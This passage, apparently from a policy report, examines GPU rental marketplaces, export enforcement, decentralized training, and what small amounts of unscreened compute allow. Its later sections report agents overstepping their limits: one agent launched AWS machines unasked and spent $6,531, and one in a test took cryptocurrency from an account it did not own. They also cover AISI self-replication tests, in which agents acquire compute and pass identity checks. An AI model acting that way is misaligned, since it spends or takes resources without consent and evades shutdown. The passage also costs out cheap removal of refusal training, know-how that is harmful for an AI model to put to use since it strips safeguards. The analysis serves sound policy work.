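### Enforcement against sellers and renters

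American prosecutions over AI chips have centered on shipments. In December 2025, for example, the Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that the defendants had exported or tried to export illegally. Shipments are easier to prove than rentals because they leave evidence such as customs forms and crates, and most rentals would not have been a crime until November 2026.

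The closest precedents for a GPU marketplace come from sanctions cases against larger software companies. SAP paid more than $8 million in 2021 to settle with three US agencies, partly because cloud businesses it had bought let about 2,360 people in Iran use services based in the United States. SAP's own audits had found that those businesses lacked adequate sanctions checks. In 2023 Microsoft paid about $3.3 million over sales to sanctioned customers in Russia, Cuba, Iran and Syria. It had often sold through partners and did not always learn who the final customer was.

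Microsoft's problem is similar to a marketplace's, since the company that controls the service may not be the one that deals with the customer. Both settlements also show that regulators pursue identifiable sellers that have money to pay. A small network run by a foundation abroad has neither an identifiable seller nor the money to pay, so a lack of penalties against it would be poor evidence that all its renters are permitted.

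Treasury can also sanction a seller itself. In July 2025 it sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to ransomware gangs and other criminals. But Treasury accused Aeza of serving them deliberately, which is much worse than failing to check customers' identities.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | GPUs | Route | Legality at the time | Evidence |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Beijing company, Brisbane, 2024 | About 2,400 | Pseudonymous platform, one data center | Lawyers saw no violation | Named broker |
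| Chinese AI developer, Malaysia, 2025 | About 300 servers | Rented data center | Renting needed no license | People involved, unnamed |
| ByteDance, Norway, from 2025 | 2,304 | Foreign subsidiary and cloud company | Renting needed no license | Chinese press account |
| INF Tech, Indonesia, 2025 | 2,304 | Contract with a telecom company | Lawyers judged it legal | Newspaper investigation; company responses |
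| ByteDance, Malaysia, planned | About 36,000 | Local cloud company | Supplier and Nvidia called it compliant | Newspaper report; company responses |
| Tencent, Japan | Most of 15,000 | Three-year contracts | Renting needed no license | Weak; customer not confirmed |
| Moonshot, Thailand, 2026 | Unknown | Third party | Disputed | Accusation by a US official |

The table is a poor sample of what restricted companies have rented, because large leases are more likely to become public than small rentals. A lease for thousands of GPUs involves lenders, a chip order and often a supplier with shareholders, and news of it can get out through any of them. A developer that rents 30 GPUs on a marketplace for a week leaves a ledger entry or a billing record that no journalist has reason to look at. Even the Brisbane deal became public because the broker gave an interview. The reports are therefore strong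 evidence that developers have mostly rented from conventional data centers for large training runs, but much weaker evidence about small jobs.

The law also gave companies little reason to hide before November 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted entities. Few Chinese developers would have accepted the slower connections and uncertain reliability of scattered machines while that path was open. Their past preference for big leases is therefore weak evidence of what they will do now that the leases need a license.

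### After the November rule

Suppliers began limiting Chinese customers' access before the rule appeared. At the start of November, Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their capacity to non-Chinese customers, and black-market prices for racks of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Oracle gave up a five-year, $7 billion lease of about 100,000 chips to Tencent in Southeast Asia after US officials objected. Chinese companies then hurried to reserve overseas capacity, and smaller AI labs considered doing the same, according to *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Reuters report it summarizes relied on three unnamed people.

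Much of that business has since stalled. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud deals, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Moonshot dropped a lease of about $150 million for B300s in Indonesia that it had reportedly planned to use for its next model. Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba had warned the rule could affect its data center plans abroad. Nvidia also began requiring smaller cloud companies to provide customer lists before it allocates them chips, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

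Early reports suggest that large Chinese customers are canceling or moving work home, and none describes a move to marketplaces. Huxiu describes developers turning to Huawei's Ascend chips and data centers in inland China. Owners have put thousands of B300s up for sale, and B300 rental prices fell by about 7 percent in a month, according to Stan. A rush of displaced customers into the wider rental market would normally push prices up. But marketplaces mostly rent out older GPUs, so a modest shift to them might not affect B300 prices.

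Marketplaces could still gain more of this demand. Small hosts may buy some of the B300s now for sale, and a host who needs no more chips has less to fear from Nvidia's customer lists. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese labs may train models at home and run them for users overseas, the reverse of their earlier practice. Running a finished model is easier to divide among separate sites than training one, so it suits scattered hosts better. The grace period for existing leases runs until February, so many customers who will need a new supplier may not have started looking.

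## How much compute the marketplaces hold and what it could train

Chinese developers who lose their overseas leases can turn to marketplaces only if the marketplaces have enough GPUs for the work. No marketplace appears to publish an audited count. The operators' figures mix gaming cards with data-center chips and busy machines with idle ones. The largest is Aethir's 440,000.

### What the headline numbers count

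A marketplace can add a GPU to its total as soon as a host registers it. A renter can use that GPU only if it is switched on, working, not already rented, and powerful enough for the job. Each condition reduces the number of usable GPUs, but operators rarely publish more than the registered total.

In its February 2026 post, Aethir called the 440,000 both "GPUs" and "GPU containers", although one physical GPU can run several containers. Only "thousands" of them are H100s, H200s, B200s or other high-performance chips. If Aethir had tens of thousands of such chips, it would presumably have advertised that, so 10,000 is a reasonable upper limit. The other 430,000 are probably gaming cards and other smaller GPUs, since Aethir also has clients in the games industry.

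The 440,000 cannot all be H100s. At $2 an hour, that many H100s would earn about $7.7 billion a year if customers kept them busy, or about $50 million for each of Aethir's 150 or so clients and partners. The chips alone would have cost about $15 billion at the H100's launch price of $34,000 (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026).

Counts of machines online can also be misleading, because some token-based networks reward hosts for connecting GPUs, which gives them a reason to report fake ones. In April 2024, attackers tampered with the device records of io.net. The company began requiring proof that each machine had working GPUs, and the number of active connections fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. It blamed part of the drop on honest hosts who had not yet updated their software. The Wall Street Journal's count of more than 40,000 chips came a few months later.

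Akash's figures are easier to check because its leases are public. In 2025 its dashboards generally showed hundreds of GPUs, including gaming cards. Vast.ai advertised more than 10,000 GPUs that year, from gaming cards to servers with eight H100s.

These figures are too patchy to add up, but a generous guess for all the marketplaces together is the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. About 23,000 of that is for Aethir, assuming it has 10,000 high-performance chips and all are B200s, which are about 2.3 times as fast as H100s. The rest covers Vast.ai, io.net and the smaller networks. Far fewer will be free at any moment. GPU-hour prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and hosts seldom leave good chips idle when prices are rising like that. If renters are using 90 percent of the total, the equivalent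 of 5,000 H100s is left.

### Compared with the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. By this measure, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips took three months to install, or 12 million if they took six.

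The total has grown quickly since then. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year as of November 2026, which implies about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The marketplaces' 50,000 would be 0.1 percent of that. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the marketplaces draw on the rest.

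A single large data center also holds far more compute than the marketplaces. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and its *AI chips* still described the site as the world's largest AI data center in November. The marketplaces' 50,000 would be less than 5 percent of that capacity. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Chinese developers also have larger sources of compute than the marketplaces. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

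If Aethir's 440,000 containers were all H100s, that network alone would have 40 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. A regulator who assumed they were would focus on the wrong risk.

### How long a training run would take

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so a more realistic figure is about 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations per second, or 20 percent of the peak.

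The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to check the assumed rate. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter used, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek did this in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Each GPU therefore averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, a little below the assumed rate. Epoch AI has assumed 30 percent of the 8-bit peak for a Microsoft data center, and using that rate would shorten all the times below by about a third.

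At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or about 69 million GPU-hours. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would need if they worked as one cluster without interruption.

| H100s in one cluster | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 40 years |
| 5,000 | 58 days | 19 months | 7.9 years |
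| 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 9.5 months |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 13 days |
| GPU-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million | 347 million |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $14 million | $139 million | $694 million |

The last column is the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI has been able to estimate. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4's release, the largest runs would now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, because the leading companies have disclosed little about their models since early 2025.

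The other two columns matter because of the law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure. These duties fall on the developer, whether it owned its chips or rented them through a marketplace.

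A well-funded developer could afford the $139 million needed to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is less than a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The marketplaces' 50,000 H100s could finish the training in two months if they worked together, but they are scattered and most are already in use.

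### Why scattered GPUs do less work

To train a large model on many machines, developers usually give each machine a copy of the model and a different portion of the text. Each machine calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections to all the parameters. The machines average their gradients, update their copies and move on to the next portion. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* describes chips repeating this cycle several times a second. Inside a data center, special cables make these exchanges fast. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* puts internet links at 100 to 1,000 times slower, though Pluralis builds systems for training over the internet and argues that the problem can be solved.

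Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long machines on home internet connections would spend exchanging data to train a model the size of DeepSeek V3. These connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second, so sending and receiving one full set of corrections to the model would take about eight days. The training needs about 235,000 updates, which adds up to about 5,000 years.

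Marketplace hosts with H100s usually have faster connections than homes do. At one gigabit per second, the same exchange would take about 12 hours and the full run about 320 years.

Two techniques can shorten this delay. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that with their method, DiLoCo, each site can take up to 500 training steps on its own before the sites combine their results, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also round the corrections from 32 bits to 4, which cuts traffic by another factor of eight. If both worked as well on a model of V3's size as they have on smaller ones, the 320 years would become about a month, and the sites could exchange some of the data while they calculate.

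DiLoCo works less well as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. By naively extending this trend, Epoch AI estimates that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations to reach the same result.

Memory is a separate obstacle. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Training needs several times more, because the server must also store gradients and running averages. An RTX 4090, the gaming card that many small hosts own, has 24 gigabytes. Sites that cannot hold a whole copy of the model must split it, with each site running a few layers and passing its intermediate results to the next. They must do this for every batch of text, so they cannot work alone for half an hour as they can with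 DiLoCo.

Sharing a model this way becomes easier as models get larger. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of the intermediate results but roughly quadruples the calculations, so the sites spend a smaller share of their time sending data. Pluralis has also compressed the intermediate results by up to 100 times.

Hosts may also disappear because they unplug a machine, lose their connection or need their GPU back. *Agora* (2026), which describes Pluralis' system for training on other people's GPUs, argues that a run on such machines has to tolerate losing machines at every training step, because stopping to recover each time would take too long. A renter on a marketplace can pay more for reliable hosts. The renter also controls the software on every machine, and so has less reason than the organizer of a volunteer project to fear false results from participants.

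### Training runs over the internet so far

Public projects have trained models on scattered GPUs. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early one that finished in 22 days on volunteers' consumer hardware. A standard server with eight V100s, Nvidia's 2017 data-center chip, would have needed more than three months. The organizers admitted only volunteers on an approved list and assumed that the volunteers' calculations were correct.

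Later runs were much larger. Prime Intellect, which also rents out GPUs, trained its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. Its sites worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about 7 minutes exchanging corrections, losing roughly a sixth of their time. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) reported training a model seven times as large over ordinary internet links. Anyone could take part without approval, and participants could come and go. To keep up, each participant needed a server with eight B200s, which costs several hundred thousand dollars.

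*Agora*'s 2026 run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, plus a few machines run by the organizers. Each node held only part of the model, so contributors did not need expensive servers.

The table gives FLOP estimates based on the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the equivalent H100 time at the rate used above.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | FLOP | H100-hours | Participants |
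|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | 42,000 | 30 contributors, up to 14 sites at once |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10^23 | 330,000 | Open to anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B on Agora, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10^22 | 18,000 | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs |

All three are small compared with the previous section's leases. The Brisbane site's 2,400 H100s could have done the work of Covenant-72B in about six days. The Pluralis run used about as much compute as 19 H100s running for the same 40 days, which would have cost about $36,000 to rent. This comparison is a little unfair to Pluralis, since the project aimed to show that unreliable consumer machines could do the job at all, and not all contributors were present for the whole run.

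Covenant-72B's training compute is above the European Commission's mark of 10^23 floating-point operations for general-purpose models, but it would have to be about 20 times larger to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 1,000 times larger to match Grok 4's.

Training over the internet may have advanced further in a later stage of model building. After a model has learned from text, developers improve it by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. This work suits a marketplace much better than training from scratch, because generating the attempts takes most of the computing and separate machines can do it with little communication, even if their copies of the model are slightly out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from an already trained open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.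 The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model.

### How far internet training could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. But the compute used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for leading models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

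Epoch AI does not expect slow links to hold these projects back. It calculates that rounding INTELLECT-1's corrections to 4 bits and sending only the most important quarter of them would have allowed a model eight times as large. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so such a run would use about 64 times the computing. Exchanging more of the data while calculation continues could multiply the computing by another four. Together, these changes would take INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, past the EU threshold, although nobody has tested all these methods together at that scale.

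The harder problem is getting enough GPUs. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centers of the time. Templar's speed is equivalent to about 2,250 chips at the H100 rate used above.

Epoch AI used two other decentralized networks to estimate how large such projects might become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. An AI training network of that speed could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took. The equipment that runs Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would buy a data center capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but would not catch up with leading developers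 this decade.

Neither comparison fits very well. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate pieces of a simulation with almost no communication, but computers training one AI model must share their results. Bitcoin's miners bought their machines because mining was profitable, whereas contributors to an AI run need someone to pay them or a reason to work for free. The range is also too wide to show whether internet training will stop at GPT-4's scale or go well past Grok 4's.

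The 2026 runs are below the earlier trend. Growing 20-fold from 6 × 10^23 FLOP would put the largest run at about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. In March, *Covenant-72B* described its run as the largest of its kind, at a twentieth of that size, and Pluralis' July run was smaller still. Two runs are little evidence, and even after a year of slow growth, the largest run could jump in size if a company with more money adopted the method.

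### Is the gap too small to matter?

Training a leading model now takes at least 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer would need most of a year to do that even with all 50,000 GPUs in the generous estimate of marketplace supply, and even if they were all wired together. A company that wants to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore gain little from scattered machines, and a government that wants to slow such a company should watch large data centers first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the usual reason for governing AI through those data centers, that they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies.

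This argument holds for the most advanced models, even if a developer combines several marketplaces. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 H100s as 250 servers of eight, spread over five marketplaces. Each site would be far below the threshold in the US rule on remote access. If DiLoCo's efficiency losses keep growing at the rate measured up to eight sites, 250 sites would need about three times as many operations as one cluster. A run equivalent to 10^25 FLOP would then take 14 months instead of five and cost about $41 million instead of $14 million. A run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 12 years. The developer would also be bidding for a large part of the available supply, which would push up the price. There may be fewer GPUs than the listings suggest, because hosts can list the same machine on more than one marketplace.

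The argument is weaker for models behind the frontier, because the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that it fell about threefold a year for language models. At that rate, four years of improvement since GPT-4 was trained in 2022 would cut the computing needed to match it from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to about 2.5 × 10^23, half of what Covenant-72B used. This does not mean that Covenant-72B matches GPT-4. *Covenant-72B* compares its results with those of centralized models trained at a similar scale, and a team needs good data and knowledge of the best current methods to get the full improvement. Better methods also help the leading developers, so a marketplace renter would not get any closer to them. The falling requirement still matters to anyone worried about what a model can do rather than who is ahead.

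The clearest example is DeepSeek V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks when it was released in December 2024. Its final training run used 2,048 GPUs and would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. The Brisbane site, with its pseudonymous contract, had enough H100s to complete the same run in about seven weeks.

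Those H100s were all in one place, so the losses from scattering would not have applied. A marketplace's total is therefore a poor guide to what its customers could train. A network with 400,000 gaming cards in 94 countries may be less useful to a model developer than a network where one host has 2,000 connected H100s and does not ask who is renting them. Marketplaces do not usually publish the size of their largest connected cluster.

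Epoch AI concludes more generally that, because developers can train models over the internet, regulators can use data centers to reach only models above a certain size. Covenant-72B suggests that this threshold was at least 5 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2026. It was already several times higher in 2024 for a developer willing to pay for one good cluster from a host that asked few questions.

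## What small amounts of unscreened compute make possible

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of GPUs for months, but running the finished model takes far fewer. A criminal group that could never train such a model can still download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run it or train it a little further for its own purposes. The marketplaces' tiny share of the world's chips may be plenty for that.

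### Running a strong open-weight model

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits each. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, which is widely used to run AI models, recommends one server with eight Nvidia B300s, or at least 16 of the older B200s. The numbers differ because each B300 has more memory. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, says K3 needs about 1.56 terabytes. Eight B200s have slightly less than that in total, while eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on.

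A B300 rented for $10.85 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so running K3 on eight of them costs about $87 an hour. Renters willing to wait may pay much less. In early September the cheapest B300 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* cost $3.51 an hour, or $28 for eight, although the lowest prices are often for machines that the seller can take back at short notice.

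Older and smaller models need less hardware. Thunder Compute says that K3's predecessors, Kimi K2.6 and K2.7, run on a single server of A100s or H100s. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, to fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The table assumes that an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, the mid-October price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and that a 96-gigabyte workstation GPU rents for about $1.40 an hour, which overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* lists as typical on RunPod and Vast.ai.

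| Model | GPUs | Cost per hour | Cost per month, running nonstop |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | $87 | $63,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 B200s | $152 | $111,000 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 8 H100s | $22 | $16,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 workstation GPU | $1.40 | $1,000 |

Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3. That advice is about efficiency, which matters most to a company with many users, and one person can manage with eight chips.

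What a renter gets for this money depends on how good open-weight models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a benchmark index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap since January at four months.

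The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks and scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older models in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged one of those models, GLM-5.2, still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

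Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

Even a model that is eight months behind can do damage. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. At the November price, $1,000 buys less than 12 hours on eight B300s. Renters don't always have to get around safeguards first, either. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave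 GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

Turning away anonymous renters would do little to keep people from using these models, because renting GPUs is usually an expensive way to use them. Running on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, vLLM can produce up to 370 K3 output tokens per second for one user, or about 1.3 million an hour. That output would cost about $20 from Moonshot's own service, based on the price of $15 per million tokens reported by Thunder Compute. Renting the chips for that hour would cost about $174, if a GB300 rents for the same price as a B300. The comparison leaves out Moonshot's charge for input, and a server that handles many requests at once would cost less per token. The newer K3.1 Pro costs even less than K3, at $10 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

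People pay more for privacy and control. A company that hosts a model can read its customers' requests and close their accounts. On a rented GPU, only the renter sees the conversation, unless the GPU's host pries. That privacy appeals to law firms with confidential files as well as to criminals. A ban on anonymous rental would therefore mainly affect what may be a small group of people who want a very large model, can afford to run it by the hour, and are unwilling to give their names to a cloud company or a model host.

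A person content with a smaller model does not need to rent GPUs. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the best models' performance within a year. If that is still true, a good gaming PC can now run a model that scores about as well as the best ones did in late 2025.

### Fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. A company might do it to teach a model the format of its medical records. The same process can undo refusal training, which developers use to make models decline harmful requests.

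This takes little computing. Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, the text of roughly 100 books, takes about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about three hours, which costs $8 at the October price. Real projects cost more, because a model that large does not fit easily on one H100 and developers rarely get the result they want on the first attempt. Twenty attempts would still cost $160. Covenant-72B, the large internet training run from March, took about 100,000 times as much computing as one attempt.

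Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with one GPU and less than $200. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests up to late 2025, says that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and that users can switch off other safeguards, such as a second model that monitors the first. In July 2026, AISI still described refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

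Removing refusals only gives the user abilities the model already has, and adding new ones is harder. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. OpenAI had far more expertise than a typical renter, so this is some reassurance about what fine-tuning could add to models of that generation. It is less reassuring about stronger models released since, which start with more ability.

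Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning. AISI says the evidence for this approach is early and its effectiveness in practice is unclear. In one 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered biological-weapons material out of the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model then resisted up to 300 million tokens of training intended to put the knowledge back, far more than earlier defenses had withstood. But by the same rule, training on 300 million tokens takes only about nine hours on one H100 and costs $24. An attacker would need more than that, but the seller still could not tell the job from a student's homework.

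Screening renters is a particularly poor defense against someone removing a model's refusals, because it only has to be done once. People already publish copies of popular models with the refusals removed, and anyone can download them. To prevent this, checks would have to stop everyone with the skill and a GPU, including people who own one. Screening has a better chance of stopping someone who wants to train a model on dangerous data that only they hold, since no ready-made copy exists. But that job may also be small enough to do at home.

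Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a service, training a model on examples the customer sends. They can at least inspect the examples, but AISI warns that this kind of access may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

### Agents that rent compute for themselves

An AI agent is software that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing programs or buying things online. An agent with money could rent GPUs without a person approving the purchase. The most serious worry is that an agent could pay for machines its owner does not control, copy itself to them, and keep running after its owner tried to shut it down.

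RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI introduced in 2025, measures some of the skills an AI agent would need to replicate itself. The agent would have to obtain the model's weights and computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and stay there. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The five best models did well at simplified versions of the tasks for getting compute and money, but struggled to copy themselves and to stay on the machines.

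AISI published these results by stage, so they do not show how often a model got past an identity check. They also come from controlled tests that were easier than the real world, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate in practice or would try to. However, the scores are more than a year old and may understate what current models can do. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, and an agent that is better at hacking is probably also better at staying on a machine.

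Agents have already run up computing bills in ordinary use. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an operator told an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. The agent started five large AWS machines without asking anyone and spent $6,531 in 24 hours on a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. The machines had no GPUs, and nobody had to pass a check because the agent used its operator's account with a mainstream cloud.

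Agents may also take money that isn't theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes a test in which an agent needed cryptocurrency for a transaction fee and took it from somebody else's account. The agent did this to finish its task, and there is no sign that it was trying to escape. But the case suggests that agents may not be limited to spending what their owners give them.

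Some sellers now let software agents rent computing power. In early 2025 Hyperbolic, an American GPU marketplace, published code that lets an agent look up available GPUs, rent them and pay from a crypto wallet. Somebody must first open a Hyperbolic account and give the agent a key to it, so the company could ask for a name when the account is opened. The same year Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, released x402, a payment standard that lets software pay for a web service with a dollar-linked token as part of the request, so the service does not need to know the customer or set up an account. Akash needed no changes to serve agents, because a program can sign an order from a wallet as easily as a person can.

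A runaway agent would struggle to pay for the GPUs needed to run a large model. Running a copy of Kimi K3 on eight B300s would cost about $2,100 a day. A model that fits on one workstation GPU would cost only $33 a day, which a small fraud or some freelance programming could cover. An agent might also avoid renting GPUs by copying only the program that directs it to a cheap server and paying for access to a hosted model. Customer checks at GPU marketplaces would not stop this, but the model's host could cut the agent off as soon as it noticed.

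Identity checks make more sense against agents than against the other uses. A person can produce a passport in a few minutes, but an agent has to steal or fake one, or persuade someone to help. A marketplace that accepts any wallet removes this obstacle at a stage where AISI has already found that models do well. A check doesn't stop the agent when a person opens the account and hands it over, as in the DN42 case, but it would let investigators find out whose agent it was.

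### Other sources of the same computing

The value of screening marketplaces depends on what a refused renter would do next.

| Source | What it is enough for | What the seller can learn | Main drawback for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU bought privately | Small and medium-sized models, most fine-tuning | How the buyer paid | High initial cost |
| Mainstream cloud account | Any of the models above | Email address, phone number, card and use | New customers may need approval for the best GPUs |
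| Hosted model | Running models, some fine-tuning | Account details and every request | The host can refuse requests or close the account |
| Stolen credentials | Whatever the victim's account allows | The victim's identity | Ends when the victim notices |
| Permissionless marketplace | Any of the models above, if a host has the right server | Email or wallet address and use | Unknown and sometimes unreliable hosts |

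Buying a GPU leaves the fewest traces. Nvidia's 96-gigabyte workstation card cost roughly $8,500 in 2025, about as much as renting one nonstop for eight months. A criminal gang could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a student. A server with eight B300s costs several hundred thousand dollars, so most people who want to use the very largest models have to rent.

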